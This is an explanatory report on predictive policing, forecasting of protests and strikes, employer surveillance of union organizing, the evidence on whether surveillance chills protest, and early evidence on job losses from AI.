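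Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, checked 23,631 predictions that PredPol made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. They reported in October 2023 that fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported, a success rate under half a percent. Each prediction covered one small square during one shift, when crime is very unlikely anywhere, so a fair test would compare that rate with the rate for randomly chosen squares. Still, predictions that are so rarely right are of little use to an officer deciding where to drive, and a Plainfield police captain said his department had hardly used the software.

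Lists of people have done no better. Chicago police ranked residents by their estimated risk of involvement in a shooting. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at RAND found in 2016 that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot later than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, which suggests that officers used the list to find suspects.

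### Who still uses the software

Several American cities that pioneered predictive policing have stopped using it. Chicago dropped its list by early 2020, Los Angeles ended its use of PredPol that April, and Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol started, banned predictive policing two months later. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, took on some of its staff and technology and sells its own patrol-planning program, ResourceRouter.

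Amnesty International UK reported in February 2025 that 33 British police forces had used predictive systems, 32 of them to forecast crime by place and 11 to assess individuals. In August 2025 the British government announced a £4 million project for an AI map that would forecast where crime is likely, with a target date of 2030. The Dutch police introduced a place-based system nationally in 2017.

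No public evidence shows that a police force in a democracy has used predictive policing software against strikes or demonstrations. The programs forecast burglary, car theft and assault, and a commander preparing for a march usually already knows its date and route. The documented surveillance of protests relies on cameras, informers and the monitoring of posts. Hubbard warns that ICE's predictive tools for immigration cases could serve other purposes in the future.

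### Forecasting protests and riots

The most thoroughly tested attempt to forecast unrest was EMBERS, which US intelligence agencies funded through their research arm, IARPA. A team led by Virginia Tech ran it around the clock from November 2012 and issued warnings for ten Latin American countries. Naren Ramakrishnan and colleagues described the results in *'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (2014).

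The system used tweets, news stories, blogs and Facebook pages, along with food prices, exchange rates and canceled restaurant reservations. Several models ran in parallel. One searched text for announcements and worked out the dates meant by phrases such as "next Friday." Another estimated the chance of a protest from the volume of posts containing certain words. A final step merged duplicate warnings and dropped doubtful ones. Each remaining warning gave a city, a date, a reason for the protest, the group likely to take part and a probability.

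MITRE, an independent organization, compiled the list of real protests from newspapers. Each match between a warning and a protest earned up to one point each for place, date, reason and group. The date score fell by a seventh of a point for each day of error, so a warning that was three days off but otherwise correct scored about 3.6 out of four.

Matched warnings scored just over 3 on average. About 70 percent of warnings corresponded to a real event, and the system warned of about 80 percent of the events on the list. Warnings came almost nine days before the newspapers reported the protest. The system did better than forecasts based on past frequency alone, and its warnings rose and fell with the huge demonstrations in Brazil in June 2013.

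Two features of the test made these good scores easier to reach. Protests were frequent in many of these countries, and a daily warning will usually be right in a capital that has a protest on most days. Much of the lead time also came from organizers' public announcements. Police could get the same information from the movement's website, as long as the organizers did not fear being watched.

Riots are harder to forecast because they are rare. Suppose 200 cities each have a one-in-500 chance of a riot in any week, and a model predicts 80 percent of riots but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet weeks. Over a year, the model would predict 17 of about 21 riots and raise about 520 false alarms, so only 3 percent of its warnings would be correct. If police sent riot squads in response to every warning, most would go to quiet cities, where a heavy police presence can itself provoke a crowd.

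Economists have also tried to forecast unrest further ahead. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Chris Redl and Sandile Hlatshwayo used more than 340 indicators to predict whether a country would have unrest in the following year, and were right about two-thirds of the time. Such forecasts may help investors or finance ministries, but police can't use them to predict the city or date of unrest.

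The best-known public systems of 2025 and 2026 forecast armed conflict. ACLED, a nonprofit that counts political violence around the world, forecasts the number of battles, bombings and attacks on civilians up to six months ahead. VIEWS, a research project in Sweden and Norway, forecasts deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Neither forecasts peaceful protests, so their accuracy is little guide to how well software could predict a march in Chicago or Manchester. Language models have made it much easier to extract a date, place and cause from a post, which was the laborious part of EMBERS. This helps more with detecting announced events than with forecasting unannounced ones. Operators linked to China have tried to use language models to track protests in Western countries.

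In May 2025 DHS hired four companies to develop AI that would turn emergency calls from across the country into heat maps and "predict incident trends," according to hacked documents that The Guardian obtained and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarizes. Its description of the contracts does not mention protests or give accuracy figures. Emergency calls rise during riots, so a finished system might show a riot spreading from street to street, probably minutes or hours after the first calls.

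## Surveillance of union organizing and strikes

Employers have gone further with forecasting than police have. Whole Foods, the American grocery chain Amazon bought in 2017, scored its stores on how likely the staff were to form a union. An employer can do this fairly easily because it already has much of the data from its work schedules, email accounts and cameras.

### Scoring stores and workers

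Business Insider revealed the Whole Foods scores in 2020, after viewing internal documents. According to Computer Weekly, the tool rated each of the chain's 510 stores on more than two dozen measures and displayed the results as a heat map. The measures included staff turnover, racial diversity, employee "loyalty," calls to a human resources tip line and distance from the nearest union office. They also included the local unemployment rate and the share of families in poverty.

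Whole Foods' data suggested that stores with a less diverse staff were more likely to unionize, according to Inverse's *Whole Foods is tracking which stores are most likely to unionize*. In a statement, the company described its map as "designed to identify stores at risk of unionization" so that it could send resources there early, but it did not explain what the resources were.

None of these measures requires anyone at the store to have mentioned a union, so a manager could act before workers had chosen leaders or collected signatures. The manager might bring in anti-union consultants or quickly fix whatever was making people quit.

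Outsiders cannot tell how accurate the map was. According to *Whole Worker Surveillance* (Glaberson, Tucker and Solki, 2026), the first Whole Foods store to unionize was in Philadelphia, in 2025. Until then, every high score was either a false alarm or a sign of discontent that never led to a successful vote, perhaps because the company stepped in.

Some products score individual workers, who can lose their jobs as a result. Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, who work for two American advocacy groups on privacy and workers' rights, describe software from Perceptyx that combines staff surveys with sales, productivity and ethnicity data to predict which sites, teams and individuals are likely to organize. In 2021 the firm IRI Consultants collected details of hospital workers' finances, families, health and temperament, and scored the workers on how likely they were to support a union.

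### Reading messages and following organizers

Walmart, Delta, Chevron, Starbucks and several other large companies have used an AI tool that estimates employees' mood from their workplace messages. Such programs typically label each message as positive or negative and chart the results by team or site, so a manager can see morale fall at one site without reading anyone's messages. A related tool for internal investigations can identify the writers. Frerick and colleagues list these companies as examples of union busting, but the entries describe what the software can do and do not mention a union campaign.

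In 2022, Amazon was considering a chat app for staff that would automatically block messages containing words such as "union," "grievance" and "pay raise," according to a leak that Frerick and colleagues cite.

An intelligence unit at McDonald's followed workers and activists in the Fight for $15, a campaign for a higher minimum wage. The company labeled them a security threat and used social media monitoring tools, according to VICE's *McDonald’s Secretive Intel Team Spies on ‘Fight for $15’ Workers*, which relied on leaked documents and two people who had worked at McDonald's. Former analysts said they had tried to use the software to work out which workers were connected. The campaign then filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, according to The Counter's *Fight for $15 files charges against McDonald’s for secret surveillance*.

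Amazon compiled more than two dozen internal reports on labor and environmental movements in Europe (Gurley, 2020, *Leaked Amazon documents describe co. surveillance of workers & environmental movements*). A spokesperson confirmed that the company had hired Pinkerton operatives to gather intelligence on warehouse workers. Amazon also monitored Facebook groups where contract drivers planned strikes. The company has denied that such programs were meant to suppress organizing, according to Capital & Main.

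Most of these facts became public through leaks. The individual cases are fairly well supported, since they rest on company documents and some confirmations, but they don't show how many other employers do the same.

### How common is it in union elections?

The most quoted statistic is that the share of US union elections involving surveillance rose from 14 percent in 1999–2003 to 32 percent in 2016–2021. These figures cover every kind of surveillance, although Frerick and colleagues describe them in one passage as a rise in electronic surveillance.

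Both come from surveys by Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher at Cornell University. For the earlier period, *No Holds Barred* (Bronfenbrenner, 2009) reports answers from the lead union organizers in 562 of 1,004 randomly sampled elections, all in workplaces with at least 50 eligible voters. For the later period, *In Solidarity* (Bronfenbrenner, 2022), her testimony to a committee of Congress, gives preliminary results from 286 organizers. Her team started with 753 elections and found contact details for the organizers of 610, 47 percent of whom replied.

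With samples of this size, chance would produce a gap of 18 percentage points far less than once in a thousand tries. However, only the later survey has separate figures for monitoring of workers' social media, phones and key cards, and people tend to report more incidents when a questionnaire lists more kinds.

The electronic part of the rise is impossible to measure because the two surveys use different categories. Both found electronic surveillance in 11 percent of elections, but the later survey uses the term for things like ID badges, phone apps and location tracking, and counts cameras (18 percent) and social media (13 percent) separately.

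Organizers cannot report monitoring they never noticed, which is why Bronfenbrenner thinks the later figure is far too low. An organizer who has just lost a bitter election may also be quick to suspect spying. Bronfenbrenner argues that surveying workers or employers instead would be worse, because workers would fear their employer learning their answers and few companies would admit to breaking the law. She also found that labor board documents repeatedly confirmed what organizers told her.

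Comparison with other tactics suggests that much of the rise is real. Employers used most of the harsher methods less often in the later period, according to Bronfenbrenner:

| What the employer did | 1999–2003 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Any surveillance | 14% | 32% |
| Fired union activists | 34% | 14% |
| Tried to infiltrate the organizing committee | 28% | 16% |
| Threatened to close all or part of the site | 57% | 39% |
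| Brought police into the workplace | 21% | 8% |

She attributes the general decline to union organizing moving toward industries where employers resist less. That shift should have reduced surveillance too, but surveillance more than doubled. The obvious explanation is cheap cameras and public social media accounts.

Capital & Main also reports that employers faced formal charges of coercive surveillance in almost 14 percent of elections, a figure easily confused with the first. It is consistent with Bronfenbrenner's estimate that unions file charges in fewer than half of the elections where serious violations occur.

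### Inside three campaigns

In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), Reiber, Kim and colleagues studied how employers used technology against organizing at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They collected 142 documents, including labor board filings, news reports and organizers' own accounts, and sorted the incidents into the four tactics in the title. "Spacing" means keeping workers apart, "screaming" means flooding them with anti-union messages, and "scabbing" means using technology to replace strikers.

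Surveillance methods varied with the workplace. Amazon workers said managers used the company's surveillance systems to separate suspected organizers. Starbucks baristas faced little electronic monitoring of their work, but they organized largely on social media, where the company's media relations staff tracked likes, shares and comments on union posts.

When graduate workers at Boston University went on strike, the university identified strikers openly, by requiring everyone else to state on a weekly online form that they had worked or lose their pay. Employers do not have to pay strikers, so they have a good reason to find out who they are. The form also gave the university a weekly count of strikers in every department, probably more accurate than the union's own.

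The study explains methods well but cannot show how common they are, because Reiber and colleagues chose cases in which technology had played a significant part. They also deliberately left out employers' versions of events, and Reiber had helped organize the Boston campaign.

### Police at a California strike

In February 2020, teaching assistants at the University of California, Santa Cruz, withheld students' grades to demand a $1,412 raise to cover the cost of living. Their union had not authorized the strike. The university, their employer, had its own police force. Emails that a journalist obtained under California's public records law show that many agencies became involved, according to VICE's *California Police Used Military Surveillance Tech at Grad Student Strike* (2020).

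The National Guard lent campus police "friendly force trackers," which the military uses to locate its own troops. VICE reported that police used them to monitor pickets. A university spokesperson said the trackers showed where on-duty officers were, which fits the device's normal purpose. The spokesperson also told The California Aggie, for its article *UC Santa Cruz police monitored picket lines of graduate students supporting COLA*, that the VICE article's headline and opening made unsupported "bold claims."

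The emails are better evidence of ordinary monitoring. Police followed student protest groups and social media to plan their response, and had access to an FBI information portal. After Senator Bernie Sanders tweeted in support of the strikers, a state emergency official asked California's main fusion center to check Sanders's schedule for a possible campus visit. The university said a visit by a presidential candidate would have required planning. No email described in the article shows the fusion center compiling files on strikers.

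Carlos Cruz, a striker who often led rallies with a megaphone, said that officers at pickets and rallies recited his full name, date of birth and hometown to him. The officers may not have needed special technology to identify him, because he was both a student and an employee of the university that ran the police force.

Beyond this strike, the evidence comes mainly from cases already described, such as DHS's subpoena for a union's financial records and the unions' lawsuit over social media monitoring. A 2012 congressional investigation called fusion center intelligence "oftentimes shoddy" and mostly unrelated to terrorism, according to Jacobin's *Government Surveillance of Activists and Labor Organizers Is Alive and Well*.

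### Strike forecasts and picket lines

Private companies also sell strike forecasts, mainly to businesses that want to protect their supplies. Maddie Chang, writing on the labor law blog OnLabor, describes a product that was first used to find terrorist threats in text copied from chat rooms and online forums. Its maker later sold the same technology for "supply chain risk management," which includes predicting strikes. She notes doubts about whether such tools work. In many cases, a buyer could learn as much from a union contract's expiration date. The software would be more useful for strikes without union approval, like the one at Santa Cruz, but those are rarer and harder to predict.

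There is much less evidence about police technology on picket lines than at demonstrations. The best-documented uses of facial recognition, drones and plate readers since 2024 involve marchers in London, observers in Maine and Minnesota, and protesting farmers in India. These cases don't show whether police have used the same equipment on strikers in the United States, Europe, India or South Korea.

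Secrecy could explain some of the difference. The Santa Cruz emails became public because the university, as a public body, had to release them, whereas a private company has no such duty. Monitoring online posts leaves no visible trace, and a plate reader on the road past a factory records strikers' cars along with everyone else's, even if no one decided to watch the strike.

Police may have little use for face searches at a strike, because pickets usually stand in one place for days and their employer already has their names, photographs and addresses. Face searches may be more useful at a march, which can draw tens of thousands of strangers. During a strike, monitoring online posts may be more useful than face searches, because posts can reveal plans as well as names.

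### Do employers' reasons hold up?

Employers say they monitor workers to prevent theft and injuries, measure performance, keep customers happy and reduce turnover. These are ordinary business needs. According to *Labor Organizing and AI Surveillance in the Workplace* (Scott, 2024), the European Union's workplace safety agency has said that AI monitoring can help check whether workers wear protective equipment.

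A company's stated reasons for surveillance are less convincing when it collects more than those reasons require. McDonald's said it wanted to identify protests that "could put crew and customer safety at risk." That would justify finding out when and where a protest will take place, but mapping the connections between workers who want higher pay does little for anyone's safety. When asked why it tracked posts about a union drive, the meal kit company HelloFresh said it had a duty to correct misinformation. But it also reported some of the posts as spam to make them less visible, which does not correct misinformation.

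Preventing turnover is a better defense of the Whole Foods map, because a company losing many workers should want to know why, and workers benefit if it fixes the problem. But a store's distance from a union office doesn't explain why people quit.

Tools with a genuine purpose can still hinder organizing. Amazon has counted conversations with other workers as "time off task," and more than 30 minutes of it in a day could bring a written warning, according to Scott. The rule applies to conversations on any topic, but it mostly hurts organizers, who have to talk to their colleagues to collect signatures.

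Workers may also stop discussing unionizing because they think they are being monitored. Glaberson and colleagues surveyed Whole Foods workers between 2024 and 2026. Of 31 who believed the company watched their in-person conversations, 68 percent said this made them less likely to discuss unionizing or stopped them altogether. The sample is very small, and workers worried about surveillance were probably more likely to respond.

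### What American law forbids

The National Labor Relations Act's ban on out-of-the-ordinary surveillance can also cover creating the impression of such surveillance. In one case, a manager pointed a camera at workers, and it did not matter whether the camera held a tape because the effect on them was the same.

The rule restricts existing surveillance much less. A company may keep using cameras or email monitoring that it installed before any organizing began, as long as it does not redirect them at union supporters. A company that monitors everyone from the start therefore has more freedom than one that starts monitoring during a campaign.

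Under the U.S. National Labor Relations Act, a worker fired for organizing must show that the employer knew about the organizing and acted partly out of hostility to it. The employer can then argue that it would have fired the worker anyway. Software that records every late scan and long break makes this easier to argue, since almost everyone eventually breaks some rule. Federal law does not require companies to disclose their monitoring, so the worker may not know what evidence to ask for. The act does not cover public employees, farm workers, domestic workers, independent contractors or supervisors.

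In a memo on October 31, 2022, the NLRB's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, urged the board to take a stricter approach and presume that electronic monitoring was illegal if it interfered with workers' right to organize. The employer would have to prove a legitimate need that less intrusive means could not meet. Even if it did, it would have to tell workers which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the data.

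A general counsel chooses which cases to bring, but only the board can change its interpretation of the act. Abruzzo's memo therefore needed the board's agreement to become a rule. Her successor under President Trump withdrew it in February 2025, leaving the older case law in place.

US labor law sometimes stops employers from monitoring union activity. Managers at a company that ran a quarantine hotel in Long Beach, California, joined a union video call uninvited and refused to identify themselves. In a settlement with the NLRB, the company agreed to post notices about workers' rights and not to watch their online meetings, Capital & Main reports. But the penalties are mild. A 2009 study by Bronfenbrenner found that the worst penalty any employer in its sample paid was back pay, averaging a few thousand dollars per employee.

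The Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959 requires employers and the consultants they hire to report campaigns to persuade workers, including any surveillance, but exempts consultants who only give the employer "advice." In 2016 the Labor Department estimated that closing this gap would raise the number of consultant reports from 387 to 4,194. These figures suggest that most anti-union consulting goes unreported.

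### European data protection and works councils

European employers face broader rules, which apply whether or not a union campaign is under way. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation puts trade union membership in the same protected category as health and religious belief, and employers may process such data only under a listed exception. A company that scored its staff on their likelihood of joining a union would have trouble qualifying for one.

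Regulators have punished employers for keeping files on staff. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million for recording details of the private lives of employees at a service center. Managers used these records in performance reviews. The case did not involve a union.

In some countries, workers can also influence monitoring before it starts. German employees may elect a works council to represent them within the company. The council has a right to negotiate over technology that monitors their behavior or performance, including limits on what a camera system records. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides.

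This works only where employees have elected a council and the employer tells it about the system. A council cannot negotiate over a private detective or fake Facebook account it does not know about. The data protection rules, in force since 2018, did not deter Amazon from compiling the European reports that later leaked.

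## Does surveillance keep people from protesting?

Surveillance makes some people more careful about what they read and say online, though the effect in experiments is usually small. Whether it keeps people away from marches is much less certain, because few researchers have studied this. Schneier and Penney (2026) nevertheless predict in *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* that the chilling effect of AI surveillance will "suffocate the very foundations" of democracy. The International Association of Chiefs of Police has made a milder claim, cited by ICNL, that license plate readers can make people "more cautious in the exercise of their protected rights."

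Researchers have looked for a chilling effect in three ways:

- **Surveys** ask people whether they would stay away from an event, or have already changed what they do. They can reach people who stayed home, but many people do not act as they say they will.
- **Experiments** tell some participants, chosen at random, that someone may be watching. A difference between the groups is then good evidence of cause, but the test usually involves an imaginary situation and a reaction minutes later.
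- **Before-and-after records**, such as web traffic, show what people really did when they learned of surveillance. Other events at the same time may explain the change.

### Reading after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents showed that the agency collected phone records and data from internet companies. By 2014, 87 percent of American adults had heard something about the surveillance.

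The legal scholar Jon Penney tested whether the June 2013 news of NSA surveillance changed what people read on Wikipedia. He counted views of 48 English-language articles on terror groups, their methods and similar subjects from January 2012 to August 2014, more than 81 million views in all, and compared the traffic after the news with the earlier trend. Traffic fell by nearly 30 percent, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), and by more for topics that people in a separate survey had rated as especially sensitive. The larger drop for sensitive topics makes fear a more plausible explanation than a general loss of interest.

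The drop could also have other causes. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably led many people to read about terrorism, and part of the drop may have come from that interest fading.

Other studies of the same period found smaller effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker reported a 5 percent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Penney writes in *Chilling Effects* that Sören Preibusch examined Bing searches and use of Tor, a browser that hides the user's identity, and found that changes in behavior "faded quickly." Some people may have switched services, since traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose after the disclosures.

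These figures cannot be used to estimate how surveillance affects march attendance. Reading an article is private, and a reader who gives it up loses little. Marchers expect to be seen, so many have already accepted some risk. But someone identified at a march can lose a job or a visa, a more definite threat than an agency logging page views.

### Experiments on speaking out

Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq and asked whether they would express an opinion. She reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring them. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), she reported that the reminder's effect depended on what people thought of surveillance. Those who considered it justified said they would speak up if they believed most people agreed with them, but not if they believed they were in the minority.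 People who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern more weakly, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. Those who opposed surveillance did not show this pattern.

The sample was small, but the result matters for the debate over public opinion because the people most comfortable with surveillance were the ones who adjusted their speech to it. In a later experiment with 540 Americans, Stoycheff (2023) compared a website notice about tracking cookies with one about content moderation. Both caused negative feelings, but only the tracking notice had a chilling effect.

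In a larger experiment in Switzerland, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 internet users 19 prompts over six weeks in 2023 (*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, 2026). Each prompt included a news article on a sensitive subject, and in a random 70 percent of cases the article also dealt with tracking. For example, one version described new abortion bans in American states, and the tracking version described women deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them. Participants then said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. Since nearly everyone received both kinds of article, the researchers could compare each person's answers after one kind with their answers after the other.

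People's comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale after they read about tracking, about half the difference between men and women on that scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the subject fell by 13 percent, which would lower a 50 percent chance of feeling comfortable to about 47 percent.

Small effects could still add up if people see such reminders every day, but the evidence for that is weak. Participants who by chance received more tracking articles over the six weeks were not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions than those who received fewer. Most people received about the same number, though, so the test was not very sensitive. The articles only slightly raised people's sense of being watched, from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5. A police camera van beside a march would be a much stronger reminder, and the experiment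 cannot show how people would react to one.

Some experiments have found little or no effect on behavior. In 2013, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. In a 2024 study by Stubenvoll and Binder, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change their behavior.

The effect may be larger where the state regularly punishes dissent. In a November 2023 experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, an autocracy, the political scientist David Karpa found that a sense of being watched discouraged political expression (*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, 2026). The effect was strongest among well-informed people, according to his *Surveillance Silences the Informed*. In a democracy, a well-informed person might conclude that the risk is low.

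### Would people avoid an event with cameras?

Surveys bear more closely on facial recognition at protests, but they measure intentions rather than behavior. The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advised the city's mayor, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners for its 2019 report on live facial recognition. Of those aged 16 to 24, 38 percent said they would stay away from events where police were using it. Of all respondents, 57 percent called police use of the technology acceptable.

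In the United States, 63 percent of people said they were concerned that cameras with facial recognition could track them at a peaceful protest, town hall or rally, including 72 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans, according to LVT's *Survey Shows Americans Have Safety Concerns About Civic Activities*. LVT sells security cameras, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this worry. People who are worried may still attend, perhaps wearing masks.

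*When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that governments use facial recognition and online monitoring to make it personally riskier to protest visibly, and that protesters respond by hiding their identity. A study that counted only the people who stayed away would miss this effect. Masked protesters still assemble, but their neighbors and colleagues can't recognize them, and that recognition is part of how a protest persuades people.

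The type of technology probably matters too. A 2025 post on the Big Data & Society journal's blog about police technology at Dutch climate protests contrasts facial recognition with anonymous estimates of crowd density and attendance. The anonymous estimates pose little risk to someone who fears an employer or an immigration agency.

### What the unions' members reported

The most detailed recent American figures come from the three unions suing over the monitoring of noncitizens' posts. Each union asked members whether they had heard of the monitoring and whether they had changed their social media activity because of it. The government's brief, by Clayton and Jude, restates the results. The last column of the table is calculated by subtraction, assuming that all the noncitizens had heard of the program.

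| Union | Had heard of the program | Of these, changed their social media use | Noncitizens who did | Everyone else who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto Workers | 770 | 471 (61%) | 217 of 257 (84%) | 254 of 513 (50%) |
| Communications Workers | 126 | 41 (33%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 37 of 117 (32%) |
| Teachers | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 43 of 54 (80%) | 289 of 954 (30%) |

Many of the people who changed their behavior were therefore probably citizens, whom the government cannot deport. Fear for others explains some of the change. Of the 332 teachers' union members who reported a change, 122 said they worried about government scrutiny of international students in their lives. Across the unions, members most often held back criticism of the Trump administration or of the Israeli government.

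The unions collected these figures themselves, for a lawsuit in which they had to show that the monitoring harmed their members. Worried members were more likely to fill in the questionnaire, and the Teachers, with more than 1.8 million members, received only 1,655 replies. The percentages also leave out respondents who had not heard of the program. Including them lowers the share of the Teachers' respondents who reported changing their behavior from 33 to 20 percent. Respondents also had to name the cause of their own behavior, which they may misjudge.

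None of this makes the survey answers false, and among the Auto Workers and the Teachers the gap between noncitizens and others is too large to dismiss. But the surveys cannot show what share of all union members, or of all noncitizens, stopped speaking out.

The unions' evidence is less about protest than about posting. Among the Communications Workers, 12 of the 126 members who knew of the AI surveillance program had changed or reduced their union activities, for example by posting less, attending fewer rallies or hiding their identity at rallies. Some members of the other two unions also reported going to fewer protests. The Intercept's *Unions Sue to Stop AI Surveillance* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, others avoided leadership posts, group chats and even voting in a union election.

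The government objected that the unions relied on totals from their own surveys and short descriptions of anonymous members. Judge Hellerstein let the case go forward and found that the unions could sue for their members and for themselves, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A judge at this stage generally assumes that plausible claims are true, so the ruling does not confirm the survey results.

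### Most people accept the cameras

In the Home Office survey, two in three adults in England and Wales approved of police use of facial recognition. Approval drops when the question mentions protest. In late 2022, Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 Americans about an imaginary government system that combined facial recognition, video and official databases. Of those told that it could identify people at an "unauthorized political protest," about 41 percent approved, according to Karpa's *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*. The figure was 33 percent among people under 30 and 51 percent among those over 60.

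Public approval of surveillance is poor evidence against a chilling effect, because most people are not planning to protest. If only 5 percent of adults might join a march and all of them were afraid to, national approval could still be very high. Nor does a tool's unpopularity prove that it deters anyone. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers in 2022, perhaps because each side was thinking of the other's protests.

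### When repression brings people out

Repression sometimes draws more people into protests. The Gezi Park protests in Turkey grew in 2013 after police treated demonstrators harshly. Selim Erdem Aytaç, Luis Schiumerini and Susan Stokes later ran experiments in Turkey and concluded in *Why Do People Join Backlash Protests?* (2018) that people joined more because of their emotional reactions to the repression than because of new information about the government.

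Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel examined more than 300 million tweets for *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020). Prominent Saudis imprisoned by the government for their posts mostly stopped criticizing it, but their followers criticized it more. In Hong Kong, Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people twice for a 2024 study and found no direct chilling effect on expression from the national security law. Opponents of the government feared the law more, but that fear was associated with tighter privacy settings and more political activity on Facebook.

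These studies concern arrests, police violence and a harsh law, which people could see and be angry about. Bystanders don't see a database search, so they have nothing to react to. Surveillance may provoke a backlash when a government openly threatens to use it, as Hungary did before the record Budapest Pride march of 2025, and may deter people less visibly when they only suspect it.

### Why a large crowd does not settle it

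The No Kings rallies of October 2025 drew about seven million people despite official monitoring, which that year included Homeland Security drones over No Kings protests (Park 2025, *Nervous about Trump's protest surveillance*). We can't tell from the turnout how many more people would have come without surveillance.

A drop in turnout doesn't prove that surveillance keeps people away, either. Tommy Robinson's London march shrank by about 45 percent, from more than 110,000 people in September 2025 to about 60,000 in May 2026, when police had announced facial recognition cameras. But the September march took place three days after the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, which may have swelled the crowd, and the violence in September may have kept supporters away in May.

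Total turnout can also hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose 100,000 people want to join a march about immigration, and 8,000 of them are noncitizens. If surveillance keeps half the noncitizens home, the march loses half the people it most concerns, but the crowd shrinks by only 4 percent, far less than the error in most crowd estimates.

Noncitizens report the largest effects in the union surveys. Muslims in New York described similar caution during years of police surveillance. A Brooklyn imam said people told him they would pray at home because of a police camera outside the mosque, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Michael Khalili, the Minnesota observer, stopped following ICE vehicles after his family began to fear he would be arrested. Disabled people who wear masks for their health may have more reason to stay away from protests because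 companies sell software that identifies masked faces, according to Tech Policy Press. It gives no figures on how many stay away.

In the Swiss experiment, women, older people and people with less education were less willing to share opinions online, whether or not they had read the articles about tracking. But the researchers found no evidence that the articles affected these groups more than anyone else.

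## Could job losses from AI feed a cycle of unrest and control?

Most of the protests described so far were about immigration, race or foreign wars rather than work. Some AI researchers expect that to change. They fear that AI will take people's jobs, that those people will protest, that governments will respond with more surveillance, and that surveillance will make the protesters safe to ignore. The argument has four links, and the evidence for them is uneven:

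- **Job loss.** AI replaces workers or lets companies hire fewer of them. Researchers have found signs of this among young office workers and in call centers, but the overall effect still looks small, and other causes contribute.
- **Unrest.** People who lose work protest or riot. Economists have shown this convincingly for England in 1830. It is plausible for AI, though so far people have mostly gone on strike or voted.
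- **Surveillance.** Governments facing unrest buy more tools to watch people. Economists have shown this for Chinese localities. It is plausible for democracies, and Britain is the clearest example.
- **Lost leverage.** Surveillance weakens protest, so the people who profit from AI have less reason to share the gains, and more workers lose out. This is conjecture. It has a theoretical model behind it but no direct evidence.

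### Are people losing work to AI?

Call centers worldwide employed 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Employment fell year on year in each of the most recent eight quarters, the only such falls the company has recorded since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing.

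Half of the call center workers who change jobs in those countries move into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent move to better-paid fields such as technical support or software.

Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reported in August that overseas call center employment was still growing fast. That is hard to reconcile with the decline in Revelio's figures for middle-income countries, although a few countries could be gaining jobs while others lose them.

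The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. It would have 33.4 million if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, summarized in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

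The best evidence that AI itself affects employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, so a slump at one company cannot explain the result. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does the work rather than helping a person do it. A Goldman Sachs study, reported in August by the Korean news site Newsway (2026), found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries more exposed to automation by AI, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States.

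Other researchers have found almost no effect on jobs or pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and reported in 2025 that chatbots had not changed their earnings or hours, ruling out average effects larger than about 1 percent. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption to the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT's release. Both studies measured average effects, which can stay close to zero while one age group does worse. Their data also predate the much more capable AI systems of 2026.

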